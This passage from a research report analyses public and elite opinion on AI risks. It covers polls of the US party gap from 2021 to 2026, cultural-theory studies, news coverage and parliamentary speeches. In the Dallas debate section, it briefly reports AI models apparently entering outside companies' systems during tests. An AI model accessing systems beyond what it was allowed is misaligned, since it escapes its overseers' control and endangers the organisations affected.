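| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 46% | 44% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often "not too" or "not at all" concerned | Not reported; 38% trust it | Evenly divided |

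Rafe and colleagues argue that these types differ in kind, not just in level of concern. The third column suggests otherwise, because each type largely corresponds to a different point on the answer scale. No type combines great concern about bias, say, with little concern about lost jobs. Some of the sorting may reflect answering habits, since some people habitually choose the strongest answer and others avoid it. Latent class analysis also assumes that, within a type, people's answers to different questions are unrelated. In this study, 26 of the 36 pairs of questions broke that assumption. The researchers attribute this partly to the shared answer format of the six concern questions and still consider the types sound. They found much the same four types when they analysed Republicans and Democrats separately.

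Demographic traits and politics predicted very little about which type a person belonged to. The model's pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much the predictors improve on guessing from the overall shares, was only 0.025. The clearest differences, all in the odds of belonging to a type instead of the Concerned Pragmatists, were these:

- Men had about twice women's odds of being AI Ambivalent, and people aged 65 or over had about half the odds of those aged 30 to 49.
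- Independents had about twice Democrats' odds of being Moderate Skeptics.
- Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in Extreme Alarm.
- Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

Rafe and colleagues also report slightly more extreme alarm among liberals when they hold party constant. But the direction of this effect is uncertain, because they describe their ideology scale as running from conservative to liberal in one place and from liberal to conservative in another.

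The claim about cultural theory rests on a separate set of questions about driving. People in the Extreme Alarm group also tended to see speeding, drunk driving, phone use at the wheel and other local hazards as more serious. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence that worldviews shape people's fears across different dangers. They did not include a worldview scale, so they could not check whether people in this group shared a worldview.

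The pattern also fits the theory poorly, because Douglas and Wildavsky expected people to fear some dangers and dismiss others. A general tendency to worry, or a habit of giving strong answers, better explains why some people worry more about everything, from chatbots to speeding. The data would support cultural theory only if they showed people with opposite worldviews fearing different things.

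*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) has a related limitation. It groups respondents who gave similar answers about AI into four "cultures", one of which worries about AI's effects but trusts the people who oversee it. These groups are useful for describing opinions about AI, but they cannot explain those opinions because they are defined by them.

### National culture and individual worldview

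Other research compares countries. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, combined a 2019 survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries with a measure of "uncertainty avoidance", or how threatened members of a culture feel by the unknown. The measure, from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, gives each country a single score, which in this group ranged from 23 for Denmark to 93 for Poland. People in countries with higher scores were more likely to worry that nobody would be held accountable for AI's mistakes, but no more likely to worry about discrimination.

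Every Dane in this analysis is assigned the same score, 23, however anxious or relaxed they are. The study can therefore suggest why Poles and Danes differ on average, but not why two Danes disagree. A relationship found across countries may not hold among individuals. People in a high-scoring country might worry more about AI because of the country's courts or newspapers, even if cautious and carefree people there held the same views on AI.

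Uncertainty avoidance is scored by country, so the evidence about its effect is also limited by having only ten countries, despite the 7,855 respondents. Wilczek and colleagues adjusted for five types of media system, each covering two of the countries, so the estimated effect depends on differences within pairs such as the Czech Republic and Poland. Britain and Ireland contribute nothing to the estimate because both score 35.

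In the same survey, Wilczek and colleagues measured each person's ideology and found differences that a national score would miss. Respondents placed themselves on a nine-point scale from left to right. Each step to the right lowered the odds of worrying about discrimination by about 6%, so the odds were about 40% lower at the right-hand end than at the left-hand end. People further right were also less likely to want government intervention and more likely to trust industry to regulate itself.

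*Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* uses data from 142 countries and finds that people in more individualistic countries perceive less risk in daily life. The paper treats individualism as a trait of countries, which can be confused with the personal worldview that Kahan's scale measures under a similar name. The United States usually ranks among the most individualistic countries, but its ranking doesn't explain why Americans disagree with one another.

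Comparisons between countries are still useful for other purposes. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares how people in Germany and China judge dozens of possible developments in AI. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries. They used the qualities people expect of doctors and judges, and the qualities people believe AI could have, to predict where people would fear AI in those roles. To study worldviews within several countries, researchers first need scales that work in each of them. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues compared cultural theory scales in Arkansas and Seoul and found that the hierarchy items did not form a consistent scale in Seoul.

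### What a direct test would look like

As of late 2026, no known study had applied Kahan's full scales separately to misalignment, job displacement and concentration of power. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used shortened scales and, of these risks, directly covered only the automation of work. The Pew questions that Rafe and colleagues analysed covered only job loss. Such a study is feasible, and *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* offers a precedent by applying cultural cognition to a specific catastrophic risk.

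A direct test would present the full worldview scales, including statements that lean both ways, before mentioning AI. It would also record party and ideology, to show whether worldview explains anything they don't. Scales that mix statements in this way have proved unreliable in some online samples, so researchers would need to pilot them and separately measure each person's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content.

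Respondents would then rate how likely and how serious each AI risk is. The questions would have to name who is responsible, because worldviews should matter most when there is someone to blame. For misalignment, each respondent would read a randomly assigned version of the question. Researchers would register their predictions in advance. The predictions below follow from the earlier descriptions of the four corners.

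| Danger described | Who should worry most if worldviews matter |
|---|---|
| Employers replace staff with AI | Communitarians |
| A few companies use AI to gain control over everyone else | Egalitarians |
| Officials use AI to monitor and control citizens | Individualists |
| AI pursues goals nobody intended, with no culprit named | No clear difference |
| The same, after a company ignored warnings | Egalitarian communitarians |
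| The same, after a government agency ignored warnings | Hierarchical individualists |

The survey would also need to ask about ordinary dangers, such as house fires, that don't challenge anyone's way of life. Subtracting a person's average worry about these from their worry about AI would help separate the effect of worldview from general anxiety. Questions about remedies would come last, so that dislike of a remedy, such as a new agency, could not influence ratings of the danger. A separate experiment could test for that influence, known as solution aversion, by asking half the sample about the remedy first.

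Such a study would have to be large. Suppose researchers want to know whether the gap between two opposite corners changes when the culprit is an agency instead of a company. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 780 people from each corner for each version. If each corner holds a quarter of the population, that means about 6,300 respondents in total, or 9,400 if the study also includes the version that names no culprit. By comparison, the informed group in the nanotechnology experiment had about 350 people.

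Interviewing the same people again a year later would test the assumption O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had to make about whether worldview shapes fears of AI or the reverse. If worldview comes first, it should predict how a person's fears change over that year, and earlier fears should not predict changes in worldview. If a party leader changed position on AI between the interviews, researchers could also compare how far opinion moved among that leader's followers with different worldviews.

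## The American party gap over AI from 2021 to 2026

Pollsters have recorded respondents' party in AI surveys since at least 2021. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, the parties were equally worried in June 2025, and Democrats were clearly more worried by September 2026. If worldviews are as stable as Kahan supposes, they cannot explain such a quick reversal on their own. Party leaders may have influenced their followers, or people may worry more when the other party holds power. Different people may also now call themselves Republicans and Democrats, or pollsters may have been asking different questions.

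### Pew's trend from 2021 to 2025

The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times since November 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in summer 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

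Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Both groups include independents who lean towards the party. The Democratic share was 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023. The Republican share fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, so it must have been about 59% in 2023. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* puts the Republican share about 15 points above the Democratic share in both earlier surveys, which implies a Republican share in the mid-40s in 2021.

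Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by similar amounts in both parties. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people of every political persuasion heard about it, so the rise doesn't need a partisan explanation. From 2023 to 2025, the national figure fell by only 2 points, but Republicans' concern fell by 9 points while Democrats' rose by 5, which erased a 13-point Republican lead. The 1-point difference that remained in 2025 is too small to mean anything, since Mahoning Matters gives a margin of error of 1.6 points even for the whole sample.

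Pew asked people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement, so the fall in the share of Republicans who were "more concerned" does not prove that they saw less danger in AI. A Republican who was as worried as ever but had started to find AI useful at work could have moved from "more concerned" to "equally concerned and excited".

### Democrats become the more worried party

By February 2026 a gap had opened in the other direction, at least on trust. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% and 60% in 2024. In the same month, YouGov (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats or independents to trust AI.

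The reputations of AI companies also became more partisan. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Two years later, Axios reported, the difference was 12 points, and the partisan gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These scores are not percentages of respondents, so they are not comparable with the party gaps in other polls. Some 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, which seems inconsistent with the 35% figure.

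Four polls between July and September asked about AI's speed, its dangers or the importance of safety. In late July YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 adult citizens whether AI was advancing too quickly. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked whether they put safety or innovation first. A few days later YouGov asked how serious AI's risks were, and published the answers in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). At the end of September the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026) summarises the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

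| Date | Source | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | Republicans +13 |
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | Democrats +1 |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in AI companies | 65% | 53% | Democrats +12 |
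| 25–27 July 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | Democrats +12 |
| 15–16 September 2026 | *Trump and AI* | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | Democrats +7 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | Democrats +24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Democrats +22 |

### How precise is a party gap?

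The Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), rounds the last row to about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans, which makes the gap look like 25 points instead of 22. The margin of error matters more than this rounding, and it is larger for a gap than for either party's share because both shares contain sampling error.

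AP-NORC (2026) polled 2,140 people and reports a margin of error of 2.9 points. For a purely random sample of n people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25/n) for a share near 50%, which gives 2.12 points for 2,140 people. Real polls are less precise largely because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population. The design effect measures this loss of precision as the square of the ratio between the two margins, (2.9/2.12)², or about 1.87. The poll is therefore about as precise as a purely random sample of 2,140/1.87, or about 1,140, people.

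Now suppose that each party has 800 respondents, which is equivalent to 800/1.87, or about 428, drawn purely at random. If the parties' shares are 75% and 50%, the margin of error for the 25-point gap is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/428 + 0.50 × 0.50/428) ≈ 0.063,

or roughly 6 points. AP-NORC's real party groups were less even, with 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans. It gives their margins as 4.3 and 4.7 points, and combining these gives √(4.3² + 4.7²), or about 6.4 points, which is close to the estimate. The true gap on speed in September was therefore probably between 16 and 28 points.

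Assuming that about 500 of YouGov's July respondents belonged to each party, the same method gives a margin of error of about 8 points for its 12-point gap. The gap in September was 10 points larger, but the margin of error for that increase is also about 10 points, so chance could almost explain it even if both pollsters had asked the same question.

### Why different series do not join up

The 13-point Republican lead in 2023 and the 22-point Democratic lead in 2026 come from different questions, the first about concern and the second about speed. Nobody knows how much of the 35-point swing comes from the change of question. Within two weeks in September 2026, the party gap ranged from 7 to 24 points depending on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties differed widely over speed, but Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize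 keeping AI under human control. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries.

Questions on the same subject can also produce different patterns of answers. In 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about the speed of AI, and almost the same share told each pollster that it was too fast.

| Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
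| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| Ortutay and Sanders, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The last column varies widely, probably because some pollsters make it easier than others to say "not sure". For example, if 10% of each party is unsure in one poll, a second pollster might get all of them to choose. If the unsure Democrats then mostly say "too fast" and the unsure Republicans mostly say "about right", the party gap grows by several points although nobody has changed their mind. Pollsters also define the parties differently. AP-NORC counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, whereas YouGov reports independents separately.

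Pew also changed the wording of its own question during the series. The 2021 version began by describing computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, and later versions left this out. The national result hardly changed between 2021 and 2022, so the new wording probably had little overall effect, but it could have raised concern in one party and lowered it in the other.

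Even when Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats, answers about regulation could make Democrats look like the more worried party. NHPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022) describes a Pew survey in which an average of 61% of Republicans worried that the government would go too far in regulating AI, while 64% of Democrats worried that it would not go far enough.

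To link two series properly, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions and measure how the answers differ within each party. The link would hold only as long as that difference stayed the same. Until someone does this, the safest evidence for a reversal comes from comparing answers to the same question over time. On Pew's question about concern, the Republican lead disappeared between 2023 and 2025, and on its question about companies, a 12-point gap appeared between 2024 and 2026.

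### Did the parties follow Trump?

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. According to The Washington Times, his administration valued advances in AI, focused on deregulation and national competitiveness, and reversed earlier federal oversight measures. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump also resisted calls to slow AI development, including from leaders of AI companies, because he feared China would gain an advantage.

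On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). His tone soon changed, and on 4 October he announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

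The party gap opened before the "hoax" remark, so the remark cannot have created it, though it may have widened it. Democrats were already 12 points less confident than Republicans in AI companies in February, and 12 points more likely to say in July that AI was advancing too quickly. Elite cues could still explain the gap, because Trump's followers had been able to see since early 2025 that he favoured the industry. Axios suggests that his embrace of AI may have reassured some people in his party, and the fall in Republican concern between 2023 and 2025 is consistent with that. But comparing only those two years cannot show whether the fall came before or after he took office.

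Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a rough test. Early in 2026 it angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards that stop its technology from being used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans take their view of AI companies from Trump, they should not have warmed to Anthropic as they did to OpenAI. In the Axios Harris poll, Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, and John Gerzema, The Harris Poll's chief executive, called it the exception to AI companies' general shift to the right. This fits the cue explanation, but Anthropic is only one company. Axios also notes that companies with narrower gaps tended to have better reputations overall. Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th, so people in both parties may simply have liked Anthropic.

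There is less sign that the "hoax" remark itself changed Republicans' minds. In July, YouGov found that 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found that 54% thought it was developing too fast. The Democratic figure rose from 68% to 76% between the two polls. If the remark had reassured Republicans, their figure should have changed the most, although the polls' different wording makes this weak evidence. A brief effect could also have faded before AP-NORC started interviewing, ten days after the remark. In Tappin and Hewitt's experiment, about half the effect of a party cue had gone after three days.

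Many Republicans may not have received a clear cue from Trump on AI. In *Trump and AI*, which began one day after the remark, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were unsure. They were also divided on his priorities, with 42% thinking that he put innovation ahead of safety, 28% thinking the opposite and 30% unsure. When asked for their own preference, 73% put safety first.

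The cue explanation must also account for Democrats, who became more worried about AI but don't take their opinions from Trump. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* describes a similar change on the most extreme risk. Democrats may have become more worried because a president they disliked supported AI, or because politicians they trusted criticised the industry. They may also have been responding to AI itself. The polls don't show which of these explanations is correct.

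### Trust in whoever governs

People may worry less about a powerful technology when their own party oversees it. In Pew surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024, when the Democrat Joe Biden was president, to 61% in February 2026. The share of Democrats with the same view rose from 54% to 74% over the same period.

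Democrats still had some faith in regulation in general. In March 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop, 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States.

This explanation fits the whole period better than Trump's support for the industry does, because it also accounts for the years under Biden when Republicans were the more concerned party. It explains the results on companies less well. The election did not change who owned the AI companies, yet the party gap in confidence in them grew from 1 point to 12. People may have expected lighter oversight to make companies behave worse, or they may have come to see the companies as allies of the president. The second possibility is hard to distinguish from following a cue.

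The two explanations are hard to separate because the president and the president's message changed together in January 2025. In autumn 2026, the message softened under the same president. If Republicans follow cues, they should have become more concerned about AI after Trump began talking about guardrails, but if they respond to which party governs, their concern should not have changed. A pollster who asked an identical question in October and December could check this. The cue is ambiguous, though, because Trump still opposes "robust regulation", and Republicans could accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose new rules.

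### Changes in who belongs to each party

People joining or leaving the party could also lower the share of Republicans who worry about AI without anyone changing their mind, but too many would have had to move for this to plausibly explain Pew's figures. In 2023, 59 of every 100 Republicans were more concerned than excited. For the share to fall to 50% through departures alone, 18 of those 59 would have had to leave, so that 41 of the remaining 82 were concerned. Alternatively, 18 people could have joined, none of them more concerned than excited. Some people did change party in those two years, but it is very unlikely that so many did and that their moves matched their views on AI so closely.

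Party switching could matter more in 2026 because Trump has lost support. AP-NORC found that his approval fell from 42% in March 2025 to 31% in September 2026, and some of the people he lost may have stopped calling themselves Republicans. YouGov partly limits this problem by weighting its samples to match the party identification that people reported around November 2024, but if its tables sort people by their current answer, former Republicans will still appear as independents. Pew and AP-NORC both use standing panels, whose members answer surveys repeatedly, so they could sort members by the party they named in 2023 and check whether the gap still reverses.

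Age could also explain some of the change, because younger voters lean left. Axios suggests that the partisan shift partly reflects young people's fears for entry-level jobs. In the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

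Age alone cannot explain the change between 2023 and 2025, though. In that time concern rose by 5 points among adults under 30, stayed the same among those aged 30 to 49, and fell by 7 points among those aged 50 to 64 and by 5 points among those aged 65 or over. If party made no difference among people of the same age, the change among Republicans would be an average of these four figures, so their concern could have fallen by at most 7 points. It fell by 9. Older people may also have become less worried because more of them are Republicans.

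### Neither party has won the public's trust on AI

Although the parties now differ in how much they worry about AI, neither has persuaded the public that it would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. In July, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked people which party's AI policies they agreed with, and 51% said neither. In YouGov's June survey, *Party Handling of Issues* (2026), 17% preferred each party on AI, while on abortion 45% preferred the Democrats and 30% the Republicans.

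Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each group said neither party was.

Opinions of Trump's record on AI are also less settled than they appear. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI, the same share that approved of him overall. In *Trump and AI*, 37% of likely voters approved of his performance as president, but only 19% approved of his AI policy and 29% were unsure about it. The polls sampled different groups, but the option of saying "not sure" probably explains much of the difference. People with no firm opinion of his AI policy may answer based on their general opinion of him when pressed to choose.

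## AI risk in newspapers, parliaments and party factions

People hear about many AI risks from journalists and politicians, who also say who is to blame. Researchers have begun to measure these messages in news articles and parliamentary speeches.

### How news outlets cover AI risks

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares English-language coverage of AI in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 40 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". After removing press releases and news aggregators, they had links to 178,172 articles. They could download only 31,252, because the others had disappeared or required payment or registration.

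OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The model assigned each harm to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers also classified 300 harms by hand, and compared with their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.90. The maximum is 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

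In all six countries, the most common category was either socioeconomic and environmental harm or malicious use, such as fraud, propaganda and cyberattacks. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 45% of South African articles and 25% of Israeli ones. These national figures may reflect individual newspapers more than countries, since the *Daily Maverick* supplied 72% of the South African articles and the *Jerusalem Post* 71% of the Israeli ones.

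Allaham and colleagues also compared the American articles by their outlets' political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appears in 37.4% of all 7,983 American articles, but in only 25.7% of those from right-wing sites. At the overall rate, about 173 of the roughly 463 articles from these sites would mention it, but only about 119 do. A chi-square test combines such gaps between actual and expected counts into one number, which is 34.89 for all five groups of outlets. If leaning made no difference, that number would exceed 9.49 only 5% of the time.

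The right-wing sites therefore account for about 27 of the 35 points. The other groups were much more alike, at 36.7% for left-wing sites, 37.7% for centre-left, 35.1% for the least biased and 40.2% for centre-right. The centre-right group, which mentioned economic and environmental harm most often, consists mainly of the business magazines *Forbes* and *Fortune*, so an outlet's subject matter may explain its coverage better than its politics does.

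Differences by political leaning were statistically significant in all seven categories, but the test treats every article as independent. Three websites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, published about three-quarters of the right-wing articles. NewsBusters aims to expose what its editors see as liberal bias in the media, so its interest in biased chatbots is unsurprising. The study provides good evidence that these sites differ from other outlets, but much weaker evidence about conservative media in general.

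### The same category, opposite complaints

Right-wing sites mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often than left-wing sites did, and examples from Allaham and colleagues suggest why.

| Category | Left-wing sites | Right-wing sites | Examples from the left | Examples from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% | Mortgage algorithms that reject applicants of colour; a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error | Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour; chatbots skewed against conservatives |
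| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% | AI spreading far-right views and false claims of voter fraud | Government using AI to promote left-wing views and suppress conservative speech |
| System safety and failures | Not reported | Not reported | Chatbot guardrails that users can easily break | Human extinction or loss of control over civilisation |

Douglas and Wildavsky's theory predicts this pattern, in which each side finds danger in conduct it already condemns. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the articles and did not count how often each complaint appeared. Counting complaints by target would be a stronger test.

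The seven categories also fit poorly with the three risks of misalignment, job displacement and concentration of power. Job loss, corporate power and pollution from data centres all count as socioeconomic harm, so it is unclear which of these the right-wing sites neglected. A government's use of AI to control opinion counts as malicious use, even though it would be a clear case of concentrated power. Misalignment shares a category with ordinary software failures.

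Differences in coverage do not show that coverage changes readers' minds. People choose outlets they agree with, and editors choose stories their readers will like, so articles and opinions could match even if no article persuaded anyone. The polls don't suggest a simple effect either. In summer 2023, about halfway through the study period, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats, although right-wing sites gave the least coverage to its economic and environmental harms. To measure an effect, researchers would have to randomly assign articles to readers and survey them again later.

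### Debates on AI and work in 33 parliaments

Politicians' speeches are a more direct source of elite cues. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search for words related to AI and automation found 19,411 speeches, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model classified 5,317 of these as concerning work. The model also labelled whether each speaker presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and which remedies the speaker proposed. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party.

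The researchers compared the model's coding of 538 speeches with a person's, and the two agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95. On 190 deliberately difficult speeches, a second person agreed with the model 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68.

Politicians are talking more about AI, and increasingly about its effects on work. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore grew from about 0.2% of the total to still only about 0.6%.

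Chueri and Törnberg sorted parties into seven families and used a statistical model that accounts for differences between countries, individual parties and years. Party family hardly predicted how much politicians talked about AI and work, but it strongly predicted what they said. The table shows estimates for speeches that took a clear view. Some speeches mention both threat and opportunity, so the two columns can add up to more than 100%.

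| Party family | Present AI as a threat | Present AI as an opportunity | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Green | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Evenly split between regulation and support for adoption |
| Social democratic | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Support for adoption |
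| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Support for adoption |

Across all parties, 55.2% of the remedies speakers mentioned were investment or other support for adopting AI. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income, only 2.3%. Within the regulation category, speakers mentioned copyright and the protection of creative work (36.1%) more often than monitoring and other automated management of workers (13.0%).

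Most surprisingly, radical-right speakers presented AI much as mainstream conservatives did. Earlier research has repeatedly found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. Many of these parties also stress order and national community, so cultural theory would predict alarm about job losses that unsettle families and towns. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties fit new issues into their existing themes, and that national competitiveness suits the radical right better than workplace regulation does. If so, a party's existing themes can keep it from voicing a fear that its own voters may have.

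Speakers who described AI as a threat usually proposed regulation, while those who described it as an opportunity usually proposed investment. This pattern could come from solution aversion, if politicians who dislike regulation play down the threat. It could also arise because politicians who sincerely see little threat see little need for regulation. Speeches alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

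Politicians from governing parties were also somewhat more likely than opposition politicians to call AI an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year. This resembles the change in the American party gap after the presidency changed hands. Ministers have to defend their economic plans, so parties may become more optimistic about AI when they take office. The study does not establish this, because it compares governing and opposition parties without isolating the effect of entering government.

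In the United States, legislators leaned strongly towards opportunity, even though most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI was developing too fast. This is weak evidence of a gap between politicians and voters, because the polls asked about AI in general and Chueri and Törnberg's study covered only AI and work. The study also focused on lower houses, which leaves out senators such as Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders, two of the best-known critics of the AI industry. Chueri and Törnberg say their evidence cannot establish that parties fail to represent the public on AI.

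### Factions inside the American parties

Party averages also hide disagreements within each party. In *AIPolitics 18* (May 2026), the political scientist Kyle Saunders mapped these disagreements among American politicians, donors and policy advisers. His map divides them both by party and by whether they support or oppose AI. Each party has a faction that supports AI and another that opposes it.

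Technology investors are the main supporters of AI on the right. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political groups that spends on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a donor. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the network thinks regulation entrenches established companies and helps China, and wants one federal law to override state rules. The network lost all three competitive races it entered in the November 2026 midterms, and responded that "2028 will show who actually cares". It supports some Democrats, so it is not simply a Republican organisation.

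Right-wing populists see AI as a danger to workers and communities. On 9 September 2026, Joe Allen, an ally of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, debated Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, before a right-wing audience in Dallas. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that Allen called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and said "these immigrants are out of control". He also said they had "broken out and invaded other companies", apparently referring to AI models that had recently entered outside companies' systems during tests. Gizmodo quotes him as saying these "immigrants" would take Americans' jobs.

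Allen's comparison presents two unfamiliar risks, misalignment and job displacement, as versions of a danger his audience already feared. If Kahan is right, comparisons like this can turn people's answers to a factual question into a sign of group membership. Smith's headline suggests that the audience liked the argument, but nobody has measured whether it changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

Less combative Republicans share some of these worries. In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro (2026) describes a group of "Skeptics" that includes Hawley, Florida governor Ron DeSantis and Utah governor Spencer Cox. They worry about American workers, families and the power of a small, unaccountable elite. Their proposals on work are often vague, which Nicastro attributes partly to Republicans' discomfort with labour questions. They still state the threat to jobs openly, although a simple version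 of solution aversion would predict that they play it down.

Growth-minded liberals want Democrats to be friendlier to technology companies. Dave Vorland, a defence official under Joe Biden, made this case in *Democrats' Techlash Trap*, a paper released in May 2026. He described Biden's technology policy as "faculty lounge populism" that failed to win over working-class voters. In a November 2025 poll he cites, seven large technology companies had an average net favourability (the share of people with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) of +34, while "Big Tech" scored −2. Saunders notes that Vorland's employer, the Chamber of Progress, has corporate partners in the industry. The poll is still a useful warning that people can like the companies they use while disliking the industry as a political target.

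Labour and anti-monopoly Democrats want to limit the industry's power. In a speech in Washington on 15 September 2026, Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, told AI executives to "stop pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs", groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Janssen (2026) reports in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that Representative Greg Casar called at the same event for a ban on AI systems too powerful for humans to control. Saunders separates politicians like Sanders, whose main concern is workers, from anti-monopoly lawyers such as Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden.

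Critics of AI in the two parties often make similar complaints about powerful companies, but Saunders argues that their remedies differ. Khan tried to block mergers, while Hawley's bills have focused on banning TikTok and on changing the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what users post.

Some people on the map also don't fit the division into supporters and opponents. Saunders counts Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, among the Democrats who support AI, but Bores championed state regulation of AI, and Leading the Future spent millions to defeat his campaign for Congress. Someone can expect great benefits from AI and still want strict rules for it, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey suggested.

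Gage describes six factions, including one that fears catastrophe from advanced AI and works with both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group in this faction, although it builds advanced AI itself. In an earlier version of the guide, Gage points out that some factions use "safety" to mean preventing human extinction, while others use it to mean preventing bias and discrimination. Politicians who promise "safe AI" may therefore be promising different things.

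### Do voters divide in the same way?

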